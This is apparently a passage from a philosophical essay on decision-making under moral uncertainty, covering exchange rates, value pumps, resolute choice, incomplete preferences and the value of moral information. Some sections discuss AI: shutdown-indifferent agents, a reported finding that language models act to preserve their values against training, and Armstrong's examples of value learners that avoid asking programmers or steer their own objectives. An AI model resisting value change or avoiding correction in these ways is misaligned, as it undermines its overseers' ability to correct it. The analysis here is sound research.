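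Comparing theories can be hard even when they agree about what has value. Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) uses theories with different attitudes to risk to argue that comparisons of moral value between theories are not meaningful. In another constructed example, two theories agree that only saving lives matters and that saving more is always better, but the first ranks gambles by the expected number of lives saved and the second by the expected square root of that number. An agent with equal credence in both can either save four people for certain or take an even chance of saving ten or none.

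On the first theory, the gamble is better by one life. On the second, the certain rescue is better by 2 − 1.58 = 0.42 units. If we set the rate so that saving one person has the same value on both theories, the gamble wins by 1 to 0.42. If we set it so that saving ten people has the same value on both, each unit on the second theory counts for about 3.16 lives, and the certain rescue wins by 1.32 to 1. The theories rank all certain outcomes the same way, but that agreement doesn't fix a rate.

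The agent can still choose one of these rates and keep to it, and the proof then shows that she can't be exploited. But the proof doesn't apply if one of her theories doesn't rank gambles by the expectation of any set of values, such as a theory that ranks each gamble by its worst possible result. The law of total expectation then no longer connects the plan's value at the start with its value at later nodes, and even an agent who was certain of that theory might make choices that conflict over time.

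### Arbitrariness or certainty

Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value across theories may still be the best approach available. Constant exchange rates, even arbitrary ones, prevent an agent from following dominated plans, and they don't make her choices depend on options she can no longer reach. None of the rules without exchange rates that he considers has both advantages.

Gustafsson also raises the possibility that rationality requires moral certainty. A rational agent would then have credence in only one moral theory, which need not be the correct one, and would have nothing to compare. He grants that this is little help to someone who is uncertain, since it doesn't settle which theory she should accept. The proposal also creates a problem for an agent who learns. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever evidence arrives, so she could never learn from a new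 argument in ethics. And if her evidence is evenly balanced, choosing a theory to be certain of seems at least as arbitrary as choosing an exchange rate.

Constant rates seem the better of these two options, but it isn't obvious why an agent should keep a rate that she had no reason to choose. In Case Two, a rate of 3 to 1 at node *a*, or 1 to 3 at node *b*, is as defensible as the equal rates she had in mind before she read the paper. Before reading it, she can see that using 3 to 1 at *a* and 1 to 3 at *b* would be a mistake. But once she is at node *a*, she will never face the choice at node *b*, and switching to 3 to 1 gives her an option that is best by that rate.

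One answer is that her exchange rate is part of what she values, like an ordinary preference. A person who prefers tea to coffee doesn't need a new reason each morning to keep preferring it. This is plausible for an agent who has come to care about her theories in fixed proportions, but less so for one who thinks about exchange rates only when she has to pick one to make a decision.

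## Sticking to a plan and choosing without exchange rates

An agent who finds every exchange rate arbitrary could try to do without one. She would prefer one option to another only when every theory she credits ranks it higher, and leave all other pairs unranked. The donor with the three clinics could then not rank any two gifts, because total and average utilitarianism disagree about every pair. Her preferences would allow her to make two gifts that cancel out, although both theories rank that below funding pain relief twice. To avoid dominated plans, she needs a further rule that connects her choices.

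### Permitted swaps that end in a loss

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent, a small improvement to one option makes her prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who ranks a six-day beach holiday with her children neither above nor below a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day to the holiday still leaves her without a preference. The same happens when two moral theories rank the options differently, as these values show.

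| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

The agent holds A+. A trader offers her B in exchange, and will then offer her A for B. The theories disagree about whether B is better than A+ and about whether A is better than B, so she may accept both swaps. If she does, she ends up with A, which is worse than A+ on both theories.

John Broome's version of the story of Abraham has this structure. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may then set out for the mountain to sacrifice his son. At the foot of the mountain he may also turn back, since obeying God is still neither better nor worse than saving Isaac, nor equally good. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, so turning back is definitely worse than never having set out.

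The trader can't count on making a profit, because the agent is equally free to stop at B. Foresight also gives the agent some protection, because she can see before the first swap that she will end up with either B, which she doesn't prefer to A+, or A, which is worse than A+. A cautious agent would therefore keep A+.

But a cautious agent can also be exploited in a longer tree that Gustafsson constructed. It uses two more options, A−, which is worth (3.9, 0.9), and B−, which is worth (0.9, 3.9). The trader offers the agent A, then A−, then B, and accepting any offer ends the series. If she declines all three, she chooses between A+ and B−.

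She reasons backwards from the last choice, where she might take either B− or A+. If she declines B, she may therefore end up with B−, which is worse than B, or A+, which isn't better, so out of caution she accepts B. The second offer is then a choice between A− and B, and she might take either. If she declines the first offer, she may therefore end up with A−, which is worse than A, or B, which isn't better. So she accepts A, although she could have had A+ by declining every offer and then choosing it.

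### Remembering what one has turned down

An agent avoids both losses if she never chooses an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, she refuses A and keeps B, and no option she could have had is better than B on both theories. In the longer tree, she would not take B− after declining all three offers, because she had turned down B, and she would not accept A− after declining A. Declining the first offer therefore leads to A+ or B. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so even a cautious agent declines the first offer.

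Elliott Thornley uses this policy to defend agents with incomplete preferences. Some writers on artificial intelligence appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that none of the theorems usually cited shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't show that an agent who violates an axiom risks following dominated strategies. That takes a separate argument, such as the one from the swaps above, which the policy blocks.

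Critics have asked how a policy of choosing B over A differs from a preference for B over A. The policy differs because it depends on the agent's history. If she had never been able to get A+, she could still choose A over B.

In 2023, Sami Petersen formalized the idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule first finds the plans that no remaining plan beats, then excludes any that were beaten by a plan that was available earlier. At the second swap, A passes the first test because nothing still available beats it, but it fails the second because A+ beat it at the start. The second test only breaks ties, so the rule never requires the agent to act against her preferences. Petersen argues that an agent who follows the rule in a tree she knows will end up only with outcomes that were undominated at the outset. He extends the result to trees with chance events, assuming the agent's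 preferences between plans are stable.

With chance events, the agent has to compare whole plans, which makes the rule more demanding than the simple policy. In Case Two, she makes no choice before she reads the paper, so she has not rejected any option. At each node, the theories disagree about whether to go up or down, and the simple policy lets her go up at both. If she compares whole plans, she can exclude going up at both nodes, since always going down is better on both theories. The other three plans are unranked.

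But one of those three plans includes going up at node *a*, and another includes going up at node *b*. If she checks at each node only whether some acceptable plan includes going up, she will always find one, and she will follow the dominated plan again. To avoid this, she must settle on one of the three plans before she reads the paper. Whether she may go up at *a* then depends on what she would have done at *b*, which she never reached, so it is not enough for her to remember the options she actually turned down.

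### Whether repeated choice fills the gaps

Thornley has a practical reason for defending incomplete preferences. He proposes building artificial agents that lack preferences between being shut down earlier and later, so that they wouldn't give anything up to cause or prevent their own shutdown. John Wentworth and David Lorell doubt that such an agent's preferences would stay incomplete. Wentworth argues that an agent using Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences.

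Petersen replies that following an arbitrarily chosen plan is not the same as preferring it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward one, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen the other. Similarly, an agent who picks B over A+ today may pick A+ tomorrow.

Treating her as indifferent would also give false predictions. If we improve B by 0.1 on both theories, an agent who had been indifferent would choose the improved B over A+, but the agent with a gap might still choose either.

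Petersen concedes that the gaps can narrow when unexpected options appear, but he sets a limit on this. If we can sort options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes, she will always remain free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes.

This guarantee assumes that if she can compare one option with a second, and the second with a third, she can compare the first with the third. An agent who ranks options only when her theories agree violates this assumption. She can compare an option worth (5, 5) with both A and B, because it beats both on each theory, but she can't compare A with B. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't obviously protect the gaps in a morally uncertain agent's preferences.

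A constructed example shows how her choices can fill them. Suppose she receives many separate offers whose values add up. She turns down one worth +1 on T1 and −1 on T2. Later, she gets an offer worth +0.9 on T1 and −2 on T2. If she accepts, her total is (0.9, −2), which is worse on both theories than the (1, −1) she would have had from accepting only the first offer. The policy therefore forbids her to accept.

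Now suppose the offers come in the reverse order and she knows about both in advance. If she accepts the expensive one, she must also accept the cheaper one. Otherwise she again ends up with (0.9, −2) when she could have had (1, −1).

Each choice of this kind rules out some of the exchange rates that would fit her behaviour. After many small trades, she will act almost as if she had a single fixed rate. This follows from the earlier result that, if an agent can randomise, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the theories' values. Accepting some of many small trades and refusing others has much the same effect as randomising.

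Wentworth therefore seems right about how an agent behaves over a long series of such choices. Petersen is still right that nothing required the agent to favour one exchange rate at the outset. But the agent refused exchange rates because they were arbitrary, and the rate that now fits her behaviour is also arbitrary, since it depends on which offers came first and how she happened to respond. If she has not ended up with a rate, it is because her choices were too few, or too indivisible to trade off against each other.

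### Reasons at the later choice

Gustafsson objects that an agent who has swapped A+ for B has no reason to refuse A. She would be better off with A+ than with A, but she can no longer have A+. Her only alternative to A is B, which isn't better than A. Refusing A because she once had A+ would violate decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available.

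In the same exchange, Gustafsson points out that the policy is an existing form of resolute choice, which he calls the Conservative Approach. An agent following it keeps to a plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. He doesn't think that wanting to avoid value pumps is enough to justify the policy, since she could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences. He also sees no reason to hold artificial agents to a different standard.

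Gustafsson's objection doesn't show that an agent who habitually keeps to her plans will lose anything. If she reliably refuses A after giving up A+, a trader can't move her from A+ to A. Gustafsson allows that she may keep B, but he denies that taking A would be irrational at that point. He therefore places the mistake earlier, in accepting the first swap, and uses the longer tree to argue that the underlying fault is having gaps at all. That argument bears on what rationality requires, but an agent without exchange rates can still avoid dominated plans if she reliably sticks to the plan she chose.

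Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, thinks we should reject separability instead. He argues that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones by their own standards, because sophisticated agents sometimes have to give something up to commit themselves in advance. Bradley and Stefánsson report in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists regard sophisticated choice as the rational kind.

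In a variant of Case Two, someone offers the agent a device before she reads the paper. It will force her to go down at either node, but it reduces the value of her outcome by 0.2 on each theory. A sophisticated follower of My Favourite Theory predicts that without the device she would go up at both nodes, with an expected value of 3.4 on each theory. With the device she is certain to get 3.8, so she accepts it. A resolute agent decides to go down and does so without the device, which gives her 4 on each theory. Whichever node she reaches, she gets more than the sophisticated agent. McClennen regards this as a kind of cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves that benefits both.

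Gustafsson replies that the comparison no longer applies once the resolute agent reaches node *a*. She has not bought the device, so her alternative to going down is going up, which is worth 5 on the theory she now finds more credible. The advantages of being resolute may have given her a reason to adopt the plan, but not to carry it out.

Defenders of resolute choice disagree about what happens at this point. David Gauthier would have her follow the plan although she prefers not to. On one of McClennen's accounts, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so she now wants to go down. Gustafsson regards that as a concession, because if she has to replace her preferences to avoid a loss, something was wrong with her original ones. He makes a similar reply to the suggestion that she might simply care about keeping to her plans. He thinks it irrational to value the plan for its own sake if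 her reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

Past events can matter because they change what a present act amounts to. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example from Peter Diamond in which someone must give a single good to either Robbie or Bobbie, who are equally deserving. Many people would rather toss a coin than just pick one. If a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, tossing the coin has a value of its own, because it gives each of them a chance. Once the coin has landed in Bobbie's favour, giving him the good is fairer than it would have been without the toss, even though Robbie's chance has gone.

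This looks like the reason Jenny needed for treating her coin toss between two moral theories as binding. But unlike Robbie, a theory can't be treated unfairly. Some moral theories do give weight to the past, for instance by requiring us to keep promises. Gustafsson accepts that separability may look less plausible if we reject consequentialism, but points out that we can treat both theories in Case Two as forms of consequentialism. The agent is then certain that only outcomes matter, but still follows a dominated plan.

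### Keeping a plan in the face of moral evidence

A resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would apply the rule once, to whole plans, before she reads the paper. Going up at both nodes isn't the best plan on either theory, so she avoids it. Gustafsson objects that the follower has to ignore the moral evidence she later receives and give special importance to the moment when she made the plan.

A plan can include instructions for responding to evidence, so whether a resolute agent has to ignore evidence depends on how she chooses her plan. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.51 in T1, and the paper has a 99 per cent chance of supporting whichever theory is true. If it supports T2, her credence in T2 rises to about 0.99. But as a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory, she has already adopted the plan that is best on the supposition that T1 is true. On that supposition, any support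 for T2 is a fluke, so she keeps doing what T1 recommends, although she is now almost certain that T1 is false.

Her plan specifies a choice for each thing she might read in the paper, and no other plan dominates it, because it is the best plan according to T1. But under this plan the paper has no influence on which theory she follows, so the first objection succeeds against resolute My Favourite Theory.

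It doesn't succeed against every resolute rule. Gustafsson notes that the Borda rule and range normalisation both recommend going down at both nodes if the agent applies them to whole plans at the start. The table gives the plans' scores for two papers, one that will leave her 60 per cent sure of the theory it supports and one that will leave her 80 per cent sure.

| Plan | Borda, 60 per cent | Range, 60 per cent | Borda, 80 per cent | Range, 80 per cent |
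|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up at both | −1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Up at one node only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Down at both | 1 | 0.67 | −1 | 0.43 |

With the weaker paper, both rules require her to go down, whatever the paper's conclusion. With the stronger one, both require her to go up at either node, and so to act on the theory that the paper supports. If she goes down after reading the weaker paper, it is because she judged in advance that its evidence would be too weak to justify the risk, not because she is ignoring it.

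Gustafsson's second objection is harder to answer. Imagine two people who both have a credence of 0.6 in T1 and face the choice at node *a*. One has just read the paper in Case Two. The other has had the same credence for years and never expected to face any other choice. Under the resolute Borda rule, the first should go down and the second should go up. The only difference between them is that the first might have ended up at node *b*, and it is hard to see why that should matter to her now.

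It is also unclear which moment should count as the start. A week before she heard about the paper, the agent may have had different credences and expected different choices, so she could have made a different plan. Going back as far as possible doesn't seem to help. Gustafsson considers a version of variance normalisation that relies on the agent's most fundamental prior credences, and finds it implausible that what the agent should do now depends on credences she had in the past.

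Moral arguments also surprise people. The paper might make a case for a third theory that the agent had never considered and that her plan doesn't cover. She could keep to the plan anyway, which really would be ignoring evidence, or she could make a new plan, which would make the moment she reads the paper the privileged one.

If an agent has constant exchange rates and has foreseen the possible evidence, she does not have to privilege any one moment, because the plan that looks best at the start consists of the choices that will look best at each node. An agent who refuses exchange rates can get the same protection only by letting a decision made at some earlier moment govern her later choices. That seems a substantial drawback, though not clearly a greater one than adopting a rate she has no reason to adopt.

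### Whether a loss over time shows irrationality

All these proposals assume that following a dominated plan is a fault. Brian Hedden, who also rejects the search for rules about moral uncertainty, argues that it need not be. On his view, known as time-slice rationality, what it is rational for a person to do at a given time depends only on her state of mind then. In this respect, her past and future selves are like other people, so she has no special duty to make her choices fit with theirs.

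Suppose one person swaps A+ for B and leaves B to her sister, who swaps it for A. The family is now worse off on both theories than before. If the first woman had no idea what her sister would do, both may have been rational. Hedden would say the same of a single person who makes both swaps at different times, because at each moment she can decide only what to do then, so she never chooses the two swaps together.

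Gustafsson agrees with part of this. He holds that if an agent's credences and preferences are rational and she makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational in itself. A requirement that applied only to the series could not guide her at any moment. But he draws the opposite conclusion to Hedden's. If certain preferences can force an agent to make a plainly irrational series of choices, he thinks those preferences are irrational at every moment she has them, even if she never meets an exploiter. He argues that whether she is rational shouldn't depend on what she happens to be offered.

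The two views do conflict here, and the case of the sisters doesn't settle which is right. The first sister doesn't know about the second swap, whereas the agent in a value pump knows the whole decision tree. If the first sister knew that the second would probably accept A, and cared about what the family ended up with, we would criticise her for giving up A+. Time-slice rationality allows that criticism, because the criticism concerns what she believed and wanted when she acted.

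In Case Two, the agent can foresee the loss before she reads the paper, but she may be unable to prevent it. If someone offers her the device that forces her to go down, a time-slice theorist can say that she ought to buy it. If nobody does, and she knows that she wouldn't keep any resolution to go down, the theorist can say that she has done nothing wrong. This position is consistent, but it concerns whether to blame her and doesn't make the dominated plan any better on either theory. She could accept it and still want a decision rule that would spare her the loss.

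Arif Ahmed challenges value-pump arguments differently. He suggests that an agent with cyclic preferences can protect herself by self-regulation, which roughly means that if she sees where a series of trades is leading, she can control her choices to avoid completing it. MacAskill and colleagues cite this approvingly when they question the strength of value-pump arguments. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward induction is enough to answer Ahmed, and cites a value pump he constructed with Wlodek Rabinowicz.

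A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it assumes the agent would choose rationally at every later choice, even one she could have reached only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this by using decision trees in which backward induction always recommends an option that ends the series of choices.

One sophisticated follower of My Favourite Option prefers a1 to a2, a2 to a3 and a3 to a1. In the tree that exploited this agent, the agent is offered a1⁻, then a2, then a choice between a3 and a1.

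Suppose she could reach the last choice without having chosen irrationally. She would still be rational there, so she would take a3. But she should have foreseen this and taken a2, so declining a2 was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally. She would still be rational there, so she would take a2. But she prefers a1⁻ to a2, so declining a1⁻ was irrational, which is again a contradiction. She therefore takes a1⁻ at the start. The argument does not require that someone who has already chosen irrationally will be rational later.

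If self-regulation means predicting one's later choices and acting accordingly, it doesn't protect her, because her predictions lead her to accept a1⁻. It does protect her if it means making sure that she takes a1 at the last choice, but then it is a form of resolute choice. A policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has turned down would leave her with a1, because she turned down a2 and the policy would therefore rule out a3.

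But she would be taking a1 even though she prefers a3. An agent whose preferences have gaps never has to do this, because she uses the policy only to choose between two options she doesn't rank. Sticking to a plan therefore requires less sacrifice from someone who ranks options only when her theories agree than from someone who follows whichever option is most likely to be right.

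## Changing objectives by learning and by drift

The proof that fixed exchange rates prevent dominated plans assumes that an agent's credences change only in response to evidence, by Bayes' rule. Moral views also change for other reasons, as when people take on their colleagues' opinions or lose the ideals they had at twenty. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He doesn't think his older self will have discovered anything about the ethics of property. If he did, he would have much less reason to stop his older self from keeping the land.

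An agent learns when evidence about which objective is correct changes its view, and drifts when its view changes without such evidence. Both can lead to the same credences, but an agent that foresees a change should prepare differently for learning than for drift.

### Paying for drift

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, gives a unit of value the same weight on either theory, and maximises expected value across theories. It holds Y, which is worth 0 on T1 and 1 on T2. It can swap Y for X, which is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, and it can swap back later. Each swap loses the agent *c* units of value on both theories. The agent knows that its credence in T1 will fall to 0.4 tomorrow, whatever happens in the meantime.

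Today X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4, so a myopic agent holding Y pays *c* to swap it for X if *c* is below 0.2. Tomorrow the scores are reversed, and the agent pays *c* again to get Y back. This is a value pump, although the exchange rate never changed. If the agent's credence kept swinging between 0.6 and 0.4, a trader could collect 2*c* on every round trip.

A sophisticated agent foresees that if it swaps Y for X today, it will later swap back and will have paid two fees, so it keeps Y. But if someone offers to bar it from swapping back, X becomes worth buying, and the agent will pay up to 0.2 − *c* for the bar. The table gives the results when *c* is 0.05 and the bar costs 0.1.

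| Course of action | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Y | 0 | 1 |
| Swap to X and back | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Swap to X and pay for the bar | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Swap to X and keep it without the bar | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Paying for the bar is worse on both theories than swapping once and keeping X, so the sophisticated agent also follows a dominated plan. A resolute agent could keep X without the bar. In Case Two, resolute choice seemed to require the agent to set aside moral evidence. Here there is no such evidence, so the argument for resolute choice is stronger.

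The nobleman's document works like the bar. Many artificial agents would have a similar reason to protect their objectives from change, because an agent that stops pursuing an objective is less likely to achieve it. Researchers have reported that some language models act to preserve their current values when they expect further training to change them.

### What makes a change count as learning

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect its credence to fall. If it is about to find out whether *e* is true, the average of its possible future credences in T1 is

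P(T1 | e) × P(e) + P(T1 | not e) × P(not e) = P(T1),

which is its credence now. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. The drifting agent violates the condition, since its credence today is 0.6 and its expected credence tomorrow is 0.4.

Suppose instead that the agent will receive evidence, and can wait for it without penalty before choosing between X and Y. The evidence will move its credence in T1 to 0.8 or to 0.4, with equal probability. The average is 0.6, so the condition holds. At 0.8 the agent takes X, which scores 0.8. At 0.4 it takes Y, which scores 0.6. Waiting therefore has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for taking X straight away.

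A change can satisfy the martingale condition without being learning. A hypnotist could toss a fair coin and set the agent's credence to 0.8 on heads and 0.4 on tails. The average is again 0.6, but the coin has nothing to do with which theory is true. The agent will end up with X half the time and Y half the time. By its present credences, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4, so submitting to the hypnotist is worth only 0.5.

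| Course of action | T1 | T2 | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X now | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wait for the evidence | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Submit to the hypnotist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The evidence does better than the hypnotist on both theories because it tends to favour the true one. By Bayes' rule, it raises the agent's credence in T1 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3 if T1 is true and 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4 if T2 is true. The coin lands heads half the time whichever theory is true.

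The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle helps distinguish learning from drift. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, states it roughly as the rule that an agent who knows what its future probability estimates will be should have those estimates now. The agent should follow this rule if its estimates will change because it learns something, but not if they will change because it is hypnotised. In the example with evidence, if the agent supposes that its credence tomorrow will be 0.8, its credence today on that supposition is also 0.8. If it supposes that the hypnotist will set its credence to 0.8, its credence today stays at 0.6.

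### Agents with a pool of objectives

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed an artificial agent that learns its objective. According to the definition quoted in LessWrong's *Value learning*, designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and a probability for each function given the agent's interaction history. That history is the record of everything the agent has done and observed. For each action, the agent works out

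the sum over possible histories *h* of P(h | action) × [P(U₁ | h) × U₁(h) + P(U₂ | h) × U₂(h) + …],

and it takes the action with the highest total. As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, the weights on the utility functions are those that would hold if that future came about.

Armstrong shows what happens if a designer replaces Dewey's weights with the agent's present weights. His agent is 50% sure that cakes are valuable and 50% sure that deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake the cake or cause the deaths, depending on the answer. Under its present weights, these outcomes score 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so the agent doesn't ask. With Dewey's weights, the cake scores 1 if the answer is "cake" and the deaths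 score 3 if the answer is "death". Asking then scores an average of 2, so the agent asks.

The faulty agent treats its programmers' answer the way the agent in the earlier example should treat the hypnotist. It foresees that it will act on different values later, and it rates those actions lower by its current values. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this design mistake without noticing.

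Dewey's formula carries the opposite risk, because it treats every change in the weights as learning. In the example with X and Y, an agent that used tomorrow's weights would prefer Y today as well as tomorrow, so nobody could money-pump it. But it would accept a change made by the hypnotist as readily as one based on evidence. If it could affect its own future weights, it might also steer them towards whichever objective was easiest to satisfy.

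Armstrong therefore proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the agent's expected credence in any utility function. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), compares this condition to a principle that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called Weak Desire Reflection.

Armstrong's 2015 paper already contains a case in which the condition is too weak. The agent can now make three of whichever thing is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will learn which is which before it acts. Without asking, it would make the easy thing, with an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But it knows that a reliable source, if asked, would say that the hard thing is the right one. It would then make one of those and score 1, so it prefers not to ask. Asking does not change its expected credence that cakes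 are valuable, which is 0.5 either way because the case is symmetrical.

The remedy is a stronger condition, which requires expected credences to stay the same given any further fact. Supposing that cakes are easy, the agent expects that asking would leave it certain that deaths are valuable, so the condition requires it to be certain of this already, on the same supposition. It therefore knows that the hard thing is right whether or not it asks, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

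### The value of moral information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best option. The same reasoning applies to moral evidence if the exchange rates are fixed. Let S(a | e) be the score of option *a* after evidence *e*. An agent who chooses without the evidence must pick one option for every case, and can get at most

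the highest value, over all options *a*, of P(e₁)S(a | e₁) + P(e₂)S(a | e₂) + ….

An agent who waits for evidence can pick the best option given what she learns. She could still pick the same option whatever she learns, so she cannot do worse, and she does better if some piece of evidence would change her choice. The theorem assumes that getting the evidence doesn't change what the options are worth.

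MacAskill and colleagues use this reasoning to work out the value of moral information, meaning anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim. In their main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give. For every $100, a malaria charity provides one extra year of healthy life, and a campaign against cages for laying hens improves the lives of 3,800 hens. She is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, and gives 1 per cent credence to the view that improving them for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy year. The expected value of giving the $10 million is therefore 100,000 healthy years for the malaria charity and 38,000 for the campaign.

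If she could find out for certain which view is right, there is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to the campaign and gain 3.7 million healthy years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years in expectation, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. In practice she could only consult the philosophical literature, and the value of doing so depends on how often, in her view, the weight of argument favours the truth.

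| Reliability of the literature | Credence in the hens if it favours them | Value of consulting it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | about $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | about $300,000 |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing |

She needs a credence of about 2.6 per cent to switch to the campaign. At 70 per cent reliability, nothing she reads could bring her credence to that level, so reading would not change this decision.

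These sums depend on the exchange rate as well as the credences. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a student can become a lawyer and give 22 relatives each 0.3 times the benefit of saving a life, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and has 5 per cent credence that they matter equally. They assume that a benefit to her family has the same value on both views, and calculate that she should be willing to spend a little over 16 of her 40 working years on ethics if that would settle the question.

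Suppose we instead hold the value of benefiting a stranger constant. If the impartial view is true, switching careers gains her 93.4 units rather than 9,340, and the information is worth 4.67 units rather than 467. By the same method, she should give up less than four months for it. Both calculations use the same credences and the same two views, so the case for years of study depends on a comparison of value between the views that neither view determines.

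MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people can estimate the value of further study from how often study has changed their minds before. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may reflect overconfidence rather than rational updating. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence also keeps people from changing their minds when they should, and that studying philosophy exposes them to more arguments. Their reply is reasonable, but people can't tell from a record of past changes how many were drift. In the example with X and Y, moving to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability raises expected value by 0.1 if evidence causes the move and lowers it by 0.1 if the hypnotist does.

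### Refusing moral evidence

Good's theorem doesn't apply to someone who follows My Favourite Theory, because she judges everything by the theory she now favours, including whether to hear more evidence. In the example with X and Y, she favours T1. Taking X now is worth 1 on T1 and waiting for the evidence is worth only 0.67, so she prefers to take X without hearing the evidence.

Case Four is a starker example. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, with a coin toss deciding which, and going down is worth 6 on both. Suppose she starts barely favouring T1 and can choose whether to read the paper. If she doesn't read it, she follows T1 throughout and expects (7 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6.5 on that theory. If she does, she expects 5 + 3ε on T1, as before. This is less than 6.5 whenever ε is below 1/2, so she refuses to read any paper that falls short of proof.

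If T1 is true, an argument between T1 and T2 can at best leave her doing what T1 recommends, and at worst persuade her to do something else. Judged by T1 alone, moral inquiry is a risk with no possible gain unless it also turns up useful facts.

The table compares her courses of action when ε is 0.1.

| Course of action | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to read and follow T1 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Read and follow the supported theory | 5.3 | 5.3 |
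| Go down every time | 6 | 6 |

She avoids the dominated plan by refusing to read. A defender of My Favourite Theory who finds this closed-minded could add a rule that one must always hear free moral evidence, but that rule would lead the agent back to the dominated plan. Gustafsson objects that the resolute version of the theory ignores moral evidence. The sophisticated version can avoid this objection only by ensuring that the agent never receives the evidence.

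Her refusal also makes her exploitable. Someone who threatens to read the paper aloud can charge her up to 1.2 units for silence. If she pays 1 unit, which counts as a loss on both theories, her prospects are 5.5 on T1 and 2.5 on T2, both lower than the 6 she could have had by going down every time.

An agent who maximises expected value at equal rates has no reason to pay. With ε at 0.1, she would go down regardless of what she read, so reading the paper is worth nothing to her. With ε at 0.4, reading it raises her expected value from 6 to 6.2. The follower of My Favourite Theory would still refuse to read it, although doing so would leave her 90 per cent sure of one of the theories.

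### Whether bargainers want to learn

Bargaining views may seem to have the same problem. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a philanthropist who is 40 per cent confident in theory A and 60 per cent in theory B. He could decide now how to allocate his money, or first study more moral philosophy, which he suspects will leave him 50 per cent confident in each. Each theory's representative is certain that its theory is true. Study would increase A's share of the money and reduce B's, so A's representative should favour it and B's should oppose it, though Plant has them the other way round. Neither cares whether study brings the philanthropist closer to the truth. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives, for whom information would have some value.

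However, the philanthropist's expectation violates the martingale condition. If he expects good arguments to leave him at 50 per cent on average, he should be at 50 per cent already. The change he foresees is at least partly drift, and it isn't surprising that someone certain of B would oppose it.

With real evidence, both representatives can favour study, because each is certain that its own theory is true and so expects its share to rise on average. Suppose again that a credence of 0.6 in T1 will move to 0.8 or 0.4. T1's representative assigns probability 2/3 to the evidence favouring T1, so its expected share is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67, up from 0.6. T2's representative assigns probability 3/4 to the evidence favouring T2, so its expected share rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

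Harry Lloyd reaches a similar result for an infallible oracle in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. The agent has 100 units of money and a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories. One good is worth 10 per unit on T1 and −10 on T2, another reverses these values, and a compromise good is worth 9 on both. Without the oracle, the theories' representatives agree to buy only the compromise good, for a total of 900 on each theory. If the agent pays *w* to consult the oracle, each representative is sure that it will control all the money, and expects 1,000 − *w*. Both therefore want to consult the oracle if the price is below 100, which is also the choice that maximises expected value.

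This answer requires each representative to use probabilities conditional on its own theory. If they used the agent's overall probabilities instead, each would expect its share to stay the same on average, so in a simple division of money neither would pay for the evidence.

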